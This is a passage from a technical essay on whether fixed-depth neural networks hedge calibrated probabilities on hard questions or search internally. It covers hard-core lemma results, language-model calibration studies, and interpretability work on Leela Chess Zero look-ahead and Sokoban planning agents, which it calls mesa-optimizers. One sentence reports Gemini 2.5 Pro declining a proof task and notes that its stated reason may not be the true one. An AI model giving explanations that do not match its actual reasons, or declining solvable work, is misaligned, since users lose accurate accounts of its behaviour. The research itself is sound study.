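"Sufficiently smaller" can mean much smaller. In the version in Kumar's *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025), limiting accuracy on the hard-core set to ½ + γ requires shrinking the circuit to about γ²/log₂(1/δ) of its original size. For δ = 25% and an accuracy of at most 55%, that is about 800 times smaller, ignoring constants. Kumar proves that a reduction by a factor of about γ² is unavoidable for nearly all values of interest. Thomas Holenstein showed in 2005 that the set can make up a share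 of 2δ of the inputs, though this requires a larger reduction in circuit size. The set cannot always be larger than that, because being wrong on half of it already accounts for all the errors.

If TC0 and NC1 differ and the second list is long enough, every shallow circuit is wrong on about a quarter of the questions, so a hard-core set can cover half of them. One such set consists of all the swapped questions and an equal number of unswapped ones, chosen at random. A shallow circuit cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it is right half the time on this set. On the remaining questions, the short product is always right.

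The questions thus divide into a solvable half and a coin-flip half, but a shallow network cannot tell which are which. Its best policy is to give every answer the same probability, 0.75. Recognising the hard-core set would lower its loss from 0.56 to 0.35 nats without changing its accuracy. So the lemma guarantees that a concentrated set of hard questions exists, but not that a network can identify it.

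The lemma assumes that every circuit of the given size fails, which is much stronger than observing that one trained network fails. It also limits size, whereas the constraint here is depth. That difference may not matter much, because the standard proofs combine smaller circuits by majority vote, which adds only one level to a circuit of majority gates. A version for TC0 should therefore hold too.

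Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, show that part of this structure is recognisable. They prove that, for any yes-or-no function and collection of simple tests, a circuit not much more complex than the tests can sort the inputs into a limited number of pieces. Within each piece, except those too small to matter, none of the tests can distinguish the answers from tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. A forecaster could therefore identify an input's piece and state that piece's bias, and none of the tests would reveal a way to improve the forecast.

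This is close to an ideal version of solving and hedging. The forecaster has nearly solved the questions in a piece where 99% of the answers are "yes", and can only hedge where half are. Each piece has a hard-core set, whose share of the piece is at least twice that of the rarer answer. In an evenly divided piece, the hard-core set is the whole piece, so a simple circuit can recognise these hard questions. The swapped questions form two pieces, depending on whether the short product is a half-turn. In both, one answer is correct 75% of the time, and the hard-core set is a hidden half. The theorem shows that a suitable circuit exists, but not whether training would find it. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends the hard-core lemma to functions whose values are probabilities instead of yes or no.

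### How well calibrated are language models?

The best evidence that language models hedge well comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

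Base models, which have only been pretrained, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. This was true of grade-school and competition-style mathematics, where the question determines the answer but a direct reply leaves little room for calculation. The result supports claim (b), that networks hedge on what they cannot solve. Calibration did not depend noticeably on size or accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Weaker models got fewer questions right and were correspondingly less confident.

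However, these results average over whole sets of questions. Among answers given with the same confidence, a model could be overconfident on problems with many steps and underconfident on those with few, and the errors could cancel out.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration with the same argument about easy corrections. To make "Paris" less likely as its answer, a model has to adjust the probabilities of its first token, which it can only do if it can already estimate how likely it is to end up at "Paris". When the answer is a single token, the model automatically has this estimate, because its output is the distribution over answers. When a model reasons at length first, it usually cannot predict its conclusion, so the argument no longer applies.

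To test this, they trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. With a chain of thought, base models were underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

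Many instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model suggests that the training objective is the cause. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses, both trained with log-loss, were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between pairs of responses.

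*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on questions whose correct answer is a set of probabilities. In one task, a model had to identify which of eight fictional types a protein belonged to. It received the starting probability of each type, the chances of every experimental result for each type, and up to six results. These determine the updated probabilities exactly. Without reasoning, five open-weight models strayed far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true type over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did. The newer models often picked the most likely type but gave it too much or too little probability. Three of them could also reason before answering, and when they did, their errors nearly disappeared.

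A model's inability to do the calculation explains only part of such an error. If the starting probabilities are equal, a model that ignored the results and repeated those probabilities would have a KL divergence from the correct answer of at most log 8, or 2.08 nats. A higher average would mean the model did worse than hedging evenly. These models also wrote their probabilities as text after further training, so the experiment does not directly measure the output distribution of a single forward pass.

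### Does confidence fall as questions need more steps?

Few available measurements compare confidence with the number of steps a question needs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) comes close. It tests models on filling gaps in proofs and reports accuracy by number of missing steps and calibration at each of five confidence levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to fill one gap, citing the vast number of possible rewriting sequences and "the high chance of error". This explanation is reasonable, but it may not be why the model declined.

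*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tests models that search for documents while answering scientific questions that require linking one to four facts. It counts a model as overconfident if the model stops searching before finding all the facts it needs. Several models, including DeepSeek R1 and especially GPT-5, stopped early more often as the number of facts grew, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained fairly stable. The increase is what one would expect if those models failed to recognise harder questions, though stopping a search too soon is different from putting too much probability on an answer.

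Other experiments vary how much a model reasons rather than how many steps the question requires. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), more reasoning made models surer of wrong answers. On questions they got wrong at every reasoning setting, calibration error rose from the lowest setting to the highest by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge how sure experts were about possible causes of cancer. The model's accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% with some and 62.2% with the most allowed.

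Models can also be trained directly to recognize hard questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and improves calibration on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. It suggests that stating confidence beforehand may lead a model to estimate whether it can solve the question, but does not test this directly.

### Two ways to hedge badly

A network can be confidently wrong on hard questions. One can detect this by grouping questions by the number of steps they need and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each group. Overconfidence also raises the loss. On long lists of A5 elements, a network that puts 0.99 on a guess has an average loss of 8.54 nats, compared with 4.09 for one that spreads its probability evenly. A network with a loss above 4.09 would do better to ignore the list and spread its probability evenly.

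A network can also hedge on questions it could have solved. Calibration alone may not reveal this, since a network can be calibrated without solving anything. If its most probable answer is right more often than its confidence implies, comparing accuracy with confidence will reveal the unnecessary hedging. Otherwise, researchers can train a simple probe to read the answer from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds where the output is spread over several answers, the network has computed the answer without using it. Similarly, chess networks sometimes find a winning move in a middle layer and then override it. The probe has to be simple because a complex one might work out the answer itself.

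A network may have enough layers to compute an answer even if no probe can find that answer in it. Training another network of the same size differently can test this. In one case, two-layer networks multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly after a change in training, so depth had not caused the failures of other networks with the same architecture.

### A test of the hypothesis

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) provides a template for such an experiment. It trains small transformers on a range of tasks at increasing input sizes, and also tests five pretrained models on inputs of size 8 to 128. It grades the models on whether they solve the task. Testing the hypothesis would also require recording their output probabilities.

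Researchers could train networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers on lists of A5 elements, with the running product as a target at every position. The training lists should cover every length in the test, so that long lists are familiar, but the test lists should be new. For each depth, researchers would plot accuracy, entropy and the gap between confidence and accuracy against list length. If the hypothesis is right, accuracy should fall from 1 to 1/60 and entropy should rise from 0 to 4.09 nats at about the same length, with hardly any gap between confidence and accuracy. Both changes should happen at greater lengths in deeper networks. If entropy stays low after accuracy has fallen, claim (b) is wrong for these networks.

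The list lengths at which a network is right about half the time would be especially informative, because very different networks can have the same accuracy there. The table compares three networks that are each right on 51% of lists.

| Network | Entropy on individual lists (nats) | Confidence minus accuracy | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain on half the lists, even spread on the rest | 0 or 4.09 | 0 | 2.05 |
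| 0.51 on its best candidate every time | 2.70 | 0 | 2.70 |
| 0.99 on its best candidate every time | 0.10 | 0.48 | 4.27 |

Only the network in the first row separates the questions it can solve from those it cannot. The network in the second row is calibrated but hedges equally on every list. Average calibration cannot distinguish the two networks, but a histogram of entropies can, because it would have two peaks for the first network and one for the second.

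This is not a demanding test of recognition, because a network can easily infer difficulty from length. A harder version would keep the length fixed and vary the number of non-identity elements, so that the network has to count them. The questions with swapped answers would hide difficulty completely. If calibration theory describes trained networks correctly, they should be calibrated at each difficulty level when counting is enough to identify it, and should output a probability of about 0.75 on every question when difficulty is hidden. Training a second set of networks with only the final product as a target would help distinguish limits of depth from failures of training.

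A version for language models should use base models, forbid a chain of thought and choose questions with one-token answers. For longer answers, researchers would need to group responses by meaning, because the spread over tokens can be misleading. A model can be unsure of its next word but sure of its answer, or the other way round (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Asking models to state their probabilities would be less reliable than reading them from the output distribution. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events in separate conversations and tested the stated probabilities against basic rules of probability. For almost every combination of model and rule, the probabilities broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios.

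## Have trained networks been found to search internally?

Claim (d) is about how a network arrives at its answers, so researchers can't settle it from accuracy or output probabilities and have to examine the computation itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. A system must form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does. The same conditions apply to internal search, with candidate answers in place of plans.

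The condition about consequences matters most. The last layer of any classifier gives every possible answer a score, so if scoring answers counted as search, every classifier would be searching. A chess network might play a knight fork, which attacks two pieces at once, because it has computed that the opponent can save only one of them, or it might play the same move because it has learned that moves of this shape are usually good.

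To tell the two apart, researchers often train a probe to read a future move from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. So researchers also overwrite or erase the relevant activations and measure how the output changes.

### How Leela learns from an external search

Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network has 15 transformer layers and processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token. It outputs a policy, which assigns a probability to each legal move, and the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

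The search program uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each round starts at the top of the tree and at every step follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions already examined below that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has followed it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c controls how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates Q for every move on the way there. Good moves collect more visits, and the engine plays the move with the most.

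This search also supplies the training target (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The engine plays games against itself, and each move's share of the search visits becomes the policy's target for that move. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the log-loss averaged over moves, weighted by these shares. This loss is lowest when the policy matches the shares.

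Researchers who look for search inside Leela turn off the external search program and use only the policy, which takes one forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) mentions a bot that played this way with a slightly smaller network and reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site, which is far better than most amateurs. The network might play this well because it looks ahead, or because it has learned a very large number of patterns that predict which moves a search would have visited most.

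### Signs of look-ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They kept those in which Leela gave every move the solver had to find at least 50% probability and a much smaller network gave each of those moves at most 10%. They also required the smaller network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

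In one of these puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4 on the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about h4. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered version.

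In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move ends lowered the log-odds of the correct first move, log[p/(1 − p)], by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move ends, had an average effect of only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

Leela computes a move's probability from the squares where it starts and ends, so information about the third move has to reach one of the first move's squares to affect the choice. Some of it travels through a single attention head, L12H12. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one number in this head that controls how much the first move's end square draws on the third move's end square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers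 together had a much smaller effect.

A simple probe could also predict the square where the third move would end. Given the square where the first move ends, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network's weights were random.

Some evidence suggests that Leela also works out the consequences of the third move. Many of its attention heads follow the legal moves of one kind of piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and stopped them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. This lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles that continue beyond the third move, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The piece-specific heads are spread fairly evenly through the layers. This fits the argument in *Searching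 for Search* that a transformer must learn an evaluation procedure separately in each layer that needs it, although the heads probably have simpler uses too.

These experiments cover one line of play at a time. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) studied this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability of roughly one half. Altering the activations on the square where one line's third move ends often made Leela more likely to choose the other line.

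So Leela represents at least two candidates, and a later move in each line affects that line's chances. The experiment is weaker evidence that the network compares them. Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability even if the network evaluates them separately. L12H12 also appears to carry information back along each line independently. The network may compare the moves only in its last step, when it turns scores into probabilities as every classifier does.

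Cruz also studied longer lines. Probes could read the fifth move and, with low accuracy, the seventh, which seems to be near Leela's limit. L12H12 also helps with these later moves, and its role depends more on the pattern of squares than on how far ahead the move is. The head matters most when the opponent captures a piece that has just moved and the player's next move lands on a different square. It responds to this pattern both at the start of a line and later on. It also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in other puzzles.

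Cruz acknowledges that the results don't show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A general procedure would be expected to reuse one mechanism at several distances, as this network does, but the mechanism is tied to particular patterns of capture and so could also be an elaborate heuristic.

### Solutions that never reach the output

Leela sometimes ranks the right move first partway through its layers but chooses another in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues read out a policy after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The final output was right on 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles,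 the solution ends in checkmate. Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of cases Leela chose a quiet move, roughly one that neither captures anything nor gives check.

One of the many layers might pick the right move by chance. Early layers often favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves are captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead. Probes could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They then took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice at the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the one important number in L12H12 removed that move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other numbers. Information about future moves can also take other routes, so look-ahead probably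 matters in more cases than this, but the experiment does not establish that all 8,648 solutions came from look-ahead.

The training loss does not reward the override. Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle to see what the training target would have been, and on average the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
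|---|---|---|
| Training target's probability for the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Second-to-last layer's probability | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Final layer's probability | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Loss at the second-to-last layer | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Loss at the final layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |

(The target's probabilities are means and the layers' are medians. The loss is the cross-entropy to the training target, in nats.)

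The last layer raises the loss by about half a nat on forgotten puzzles and lowers it by about the same amount on solved ones. The sorting guarantees some of this contrast, because the last layer is by definition wrong on forgotten puzzles and right on solved ones. But the contrast also suggests why training would leave the override in place. These puzzles probably never came up in training, and a preference that lowers the loss in ordinary games can survive even if it raises the loss in rare positions.

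Sandmann and colleagues argue that the preference is for safe play. They measured how strongly the policy favours moves that reduce the opponent's threats, found the direction in the activations that increases this preference, and shifted the second-to-last layer's activations in the opposite direction. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

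With the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than uncover solutions the network had already found. It makes aggressive moves more likely, and the winning move in a puzzle is usually aggressive. Sandmann and colleagues supported the idea of an override more directly in a related experiment, where steering the network toward aggression at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer.

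These results complicate the distinction between solving and hedging, because a network can give a spread-out answer to a problem it has solved internally. On forgotten puzzles, Leela's final policy gives the correct move an average of 16.9%, drawing moves 28.3% and losing moves 27.0%, with nearly all the rest on moves that slightly favour one side. Anyone who saw only this distribution would conclude that the puzzle was too hard for the network. Judging from outputs alone can therefore understate what a network computes.

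Leela may have solved these puzzles only partly. In the 2,068 puzzles where the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, its median probability at that layer was only 0.39. The network's estimate of its winning chances, which comes from the same layers as the policy, averaged 21.6% on forgotten puzzles and rose to 75.6% after the correct move was played. One forward pass had apparently identified the right move without establishing that it worked. If sacrifices that look this promising usually fail in ordinary games, giving them a low probability is a sensible hedge. Sandmann and colleagues did not measure how often such sacrifices fail, but they suggest that the preference for safety suits the games Leela trained on.

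The external search can supply the missing computation, much as a chain of thought does for a language model. The engine played the correct move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when the search could examine only eight positions, and in 99.1% when it could examine 2,048.

The spread of Leela's policy does not show how close the network is to an answer either. On 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the typical entropy changed little from layer to layer, but the ranking of the moves was almost unrelated to the final ranking until the last few layers. In one puzzle that Leela solved, the correct move, a knight sacrifice, was the top choice at layer 6 with a probability of 26.7%. A queen check that loses the queen then overtook it. At layer 12 a rook move led with 51.7%, and the sacrifice finished with 87.5%. An intermediate layer may thus give a high probability to the wrong move, so falling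 entropy would be a poor sign that the network had solved the position.

Policies read from the middle layers are only slightly stronger than those read from layer 5, but playing strength rises steeply from about layer 11. L12H12 acts during this rise, which is consistent with look-ahead contributing to it, though the last layers also change many other things.

### Planning in Sokoban

Clearer evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied an agent trained on the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. On each turn, the agent runs through its three layers three times and carries its activations over to the next turn.

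For each square, probes could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five turns, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the routes matched its later moves more closely. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time around when probes could first detect its routes reliably.

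The routes also guide what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent could push a box to a target by a short route or a long one. It normally took the short route. When they altered the activations in the third layer to represent the long route, the agent took it 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% after random alterations of similar size.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another agent with the same design. The agent's activations form 96 channels, each a grid laid over the board, and 59 of them hold planned paths. For example, a high value on a square in one of the "right" channels means that a box there will go right. Erasing what 37 of these path channels had stored from earlier turns reduced the agent's success rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that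 do not hold paths.

The agent's learned connections extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it so another can replace it. When two routes would move a box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, one soon displaced the other, but both stayed active after Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. The agent had trained only on boards ten squares wide, but strengthening the path-extending connections by 40% let it plan far enough to solve a level forty squares wide.

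This agent meets all three conditions. It builds candidate routes, tests them against the layout of the level and acts on the one that remains. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization* for a trained network that itself carries out an optimisation. Its internal values do not quite match the reward, because training deducted 0.1 points for every step but the path channels do not record how long a route is. The agent still usually takes shorter routes, because they connect first.

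Unlike a fixed-depth predictor, the Sokoban agents learned from rewards for completing levels rather than from log-loss. They also reuse the same connections on every run and carry unfinished plans from turn to turn, which a fixed-depth transformer does not do. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent based on a ResNet, an image-processing design whose layers each run only once. So planning may not require recurrence, but that agent learned from rewards too.

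### Procedures and heuristics that do not search

A network can sometimes find a path without comparing any candidates. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, examined a transformer that had learned to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal. The transformer starts at the goal and climbs toward the root, one level per layer. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so it never has to choose between branches, as it would if it started at the root.

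If the path has more levels than the network has layers, the network climbs from several nodes in parallel and joins the stretches. On problems too deep for this method, it falls back on simple heuristics. It also looks one step ahead by checking whether the current node's children are leaves, the ends of branches. This comes closer to evaluating candidates, since a leaf other than the goal is a dead end.

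The switch to heuristics resembles the solved-hedged boundary, though testing claim (b) here would require the network's probabilities on long paths.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses the same task for a transformer with only one layer, which writes its path one step at a time. To give the path from the root to the goal, it first writes the path from the goal back to the root and then reverses it. It uses written steps in place of more layers, but it still does not compare possible paths.

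Language models may not even use a general procedure for arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), whose work Sandmann and colleagues contrast with their own, found that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of heuristics. For 47 + 38, for example, one rule might favour every answer from 80 to 89 and another every answer ending in 5. Only 85 satisfies both. A network could learn to solve a wider range of problems by adding more rules of this kind, without ever working out what follows from a candidate answer.

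Other networks have learned to multiply four-digit numbers or track reshuffled objects by following a procedure that involves no search. So finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to support claim (d).

### Does difficulty cause the look-ahead?

Leela provides the best evidence that a fixed-depth network trained on a form of log-loss can look ahead, but this evidence does not show that hard positions led it to do so. Jenner and colleagues expected look-ahead to be easiest to find in puzzles that the smaller network failed, so they selected those. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere. Leela might run the same computation on every position, including those where a simple rule gives the right move. Checking this would require the same measurements on easy puzzles. It would also require changing the method for altering positions, because the current method selects alterations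 that a weaker network overlooks.

The selection may have picked out something other than difficulty. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection. This is often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The signs of look-ahead were generally much stronger in these same-square puzzles than in the others, and Cruz's results link L12H12 to the same pattern. Some of the apparent response to difficulty could be a specialised method for sacrifices, which small networks happen to miss.

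Leela's training target is another possible cause. The network learns to predict how a search program distributed its visits among moves, so computing some of the same lines of play would help it even in positions that are not especially hard.

Claim (d) also predicts that networks will search internally more as they grow and solve harder instances. The chess experiments do not measure this trend. Jenner and colleagues used the smaller network, which had 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million and a different architecture, to select and alter puzzles, but did not test it for look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks of different sizes but tested only one for look-ahead. Without the same tests on networks of different depths, we can't tell whether Leela's ability to solve hard puzzles led it to learn look-ahead or resulted partly from look-ahead.

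## Does pushing the boundary outward favour internal search?

Claim (d) says that solving harder questions drives a network toward partial internal search. The chess and Sokoban findings show that training can produce look-ahead, but not that hard questions are what cause it. The case for a causal link rests on what training rewards, and it needs four premises:

- As a network solves the easy instances, most of the loss it could still remove comes from hard ones.
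- Each stored rule covers fewer of the hard instances, so rules achieve less and less for the parameters they take up.
- A computation fitted to the particular instance, such as a search, covers more of them with the same parameters.
- Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps that lower the loss, can find such a computation.

If all four conditions hold, training should increasingly favour computation fitted to the instance over stored rules. But such computation need not be search. For example, a network that multiplies a list of group elements in pairs fits its computation to the list but never compares candidates.

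### How much loss the hard instances hold

The premise that the remaining loss comes from questions on which the network hedges is almost a matter of arithmetic, because the network has hardly any loss left on questions it solves. But no computation can remove the part of this loss due to randomness or missing evidence, and very hard questions may be too rare to contribute much to it.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, show how such rarity can arise. They trained small transformers to choose the next step on a path through a graph with one-way links. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps the network must follow from the start to find the goal. Most randomly generated graphs needed a look-ahead of only one or two, and larger values were exponentially rarer. A transformer trained on these graphs did poorly at a look-ahead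 of five, even though its training data included such cases.

Suppose half of all questions need one step of look-ahead, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and so on. Suppose also that a network that cannot look far enough hedges evenly between two routes. Going from two steps to three then lowers the average loss by 0.087 nats, but going from nine to ten lowers it by only 0.0007. If each step offers two choices, the number of routes to examine doubles with each extra step. The remaining loss does come from increasingly hard questions, but each extra step removes less of it and requires examining more routes.

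### When stored rules keep up

The Collatz task shows that each new rule can cover fewer cases without creating pressure for a better method, because the remaining loss shrinks just as fast. A class with k moves up and k′ halvings contains one in every 2^(k+k′) odd numbers. The 45 classes in which k + k′ is at most 10 together contain 98.9% of the inputs, and a rule for the next class would cover only one input in 2,048.

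Rules do much worse when hard instances share no surface features. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central source. The network is given all the links and the node at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. With two branches of three nodes and fifty possible labels, there are about 500 billion questions. The branches all have the same shape, so no rule based on appearance can do better than guessing among the source's neighbours. But following the links back from the end node to the source answers every question.

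This supports the premise that fitted computation covers more cases, but the procedure is not a search. Like the tree-climbing transformer described earlier, a network that works backwards never has to choose between branches. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis examined a small transformer that had learned the task with three or more branches and found that its attention concentrated on the path from the end node to the source. They call this latent planning, but the network may just be following the only route back.

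### Parallel shortcuts

Some problems that seem to require many steps can be solved in very few, as the doubling trick shows. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate many finite-state machines, which read symbols one at a time and update a state, with a depth that doesn't grow with the length of the input.

One of their examples is a walker on a line of squares with a wall at each end. Each symbol tells the walker to go left or right, and a wall blocks any move into it. A transformer can work out where the walker ends up in two layers, however long the list of moves, even though this seems to require following every move. It finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds up the moves since then.

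Networks learned shortcuts for a wide variety of machines through ordinary training, but these shortcuts were brittle and often failed on sequences longer than those in training. Even so, a network can push the boundary outward by compressing a long calculation into a few layers, without proposing candidates.

Tao and Barkeshli's networks seem to predict pseudorandom generators by exploiting the regular repetition of binary digits, as the networks trained on simpler generators did. They are evidently not trying every setting of the generator and discarding those that do not fit the outputs, though the task seems suited to such a search. In Tao and Barkeshli's comparison, raising the modulus m from 2^16 to 2^22 multiplies the compute for a brute-force search by about 33,000. The compute their networks used to make accurate predictions grew in proportion to m^0.53, which is only a ninefold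 increase, though they expect it to grow faster once sequences are long relative to the network's width.

Graphs with many branches and dead ends provide better evidence for search. Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on graphs designed to make heuristics useless, with every look-ahead up to 20 equally common. The networks learned to find the next step almost perfectly. The researchers traced which attention operations affected the answer and found that the networks store, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets, which can double the distance covered.

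This comes close to internal search. The next nodes are the candidates, and a candidate passes if the goal can be reached from it. The network works out which nodes can be reached from every node at once, instead of following promising routes first. So log-loss can lead a fixed-depth transformer to something like an exhaustive search, at least when the designers of the training data have removed the easier alternatives.

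### Rule 30 and the hidden cells

Finzi and colleagues report two directly relevant experiments with elementary cellular automata. An automaton of this kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The 256 possible rules are numbered. Rule 30 produces rows that look random, and researchers believe it is hard to run backwards.

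Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 32 cells and applied Rule 30 four times. They hid the first h cells of the starting row, with h between 0 and 5, and trained a three-layer transformer to predict the final row one cell at a time. The program that generates the data only has to apply the rule. To predict well, the network also has to infer the hidden cells from the part of the final row it has already seen.

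With h hidden cells, each question has 2^h possible starting rows. If they all lead to different final rows, no predictor can have an average loss below h bits for the whole row (one bit is 0.69 nats). The ideal predictor could reach this limit by working out the final row for every candidate, forecasting each cell from the share of remaining candidates that give it a 1, and then dropping those that got the cell wrong. With five hidden cells, it would start with 32 candidates and lose five bits in total. Those hidden cells can affect 13 cells of the final row, so a predictor that gave even odds on each of the 13 would lose 13 bits.

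The networks' loss fell to h bits, but the compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues describe this growth as consistent with the networks passing all 2^h candidates through the rule and eliminating those that do not fit. If the networks do this, they are searching internally.

However, the evidence for that reading comes from loss curves, not from the networks' internals. All the networks had three layers and the same width, so a forward pass took about the same amount of computation whether one cell was hidden or five. The networks needed more training when more cells were hidden, which shows that the solution became harder to find, but not that the network went through more candidates each time it answered. An appendix to the same paper also puts the relevant compute well below what trying every combination would need, which is hard to reconcile with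 the idea that the networks do so.

Some of the hidden cells can also be recovered without trying candidates. Under Rule 30, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next value. After four steps, a final cell depends on nine starting cells, and changing the leftmost one always flips it. Anyone who knows the final cell and the other eight starting cells can therefore calculate the leftmost one. The hidden cells lie side by side, so this method recovers them one by one from right to left once enough of the final row is visible. Nobody has checked whether the networks use this method, try candidates, or have learned a formula for each affected cell.

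The experiment shows that log-loss can reward a kind of inference that the data-generating program never carries out, and that such inference can become exponentially harder to learn as the number of possibilities grows.

### Rule 54 and the switch to simulation

Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. An observer with enough computation can predict a distant row by applying the rule repeatedly, while one with less can learn how the patterns move and what happens when they collide.

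Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some models predicted it directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. The version with the most stages, 16, wrote every fourth row. They call the second kind looped models, but the extra steps come from writing rows and reading them back, much like a chain of thought. They compared the models by total description length, which is epiplexity plus remaining loss, and counted the intermediate rows in that total.

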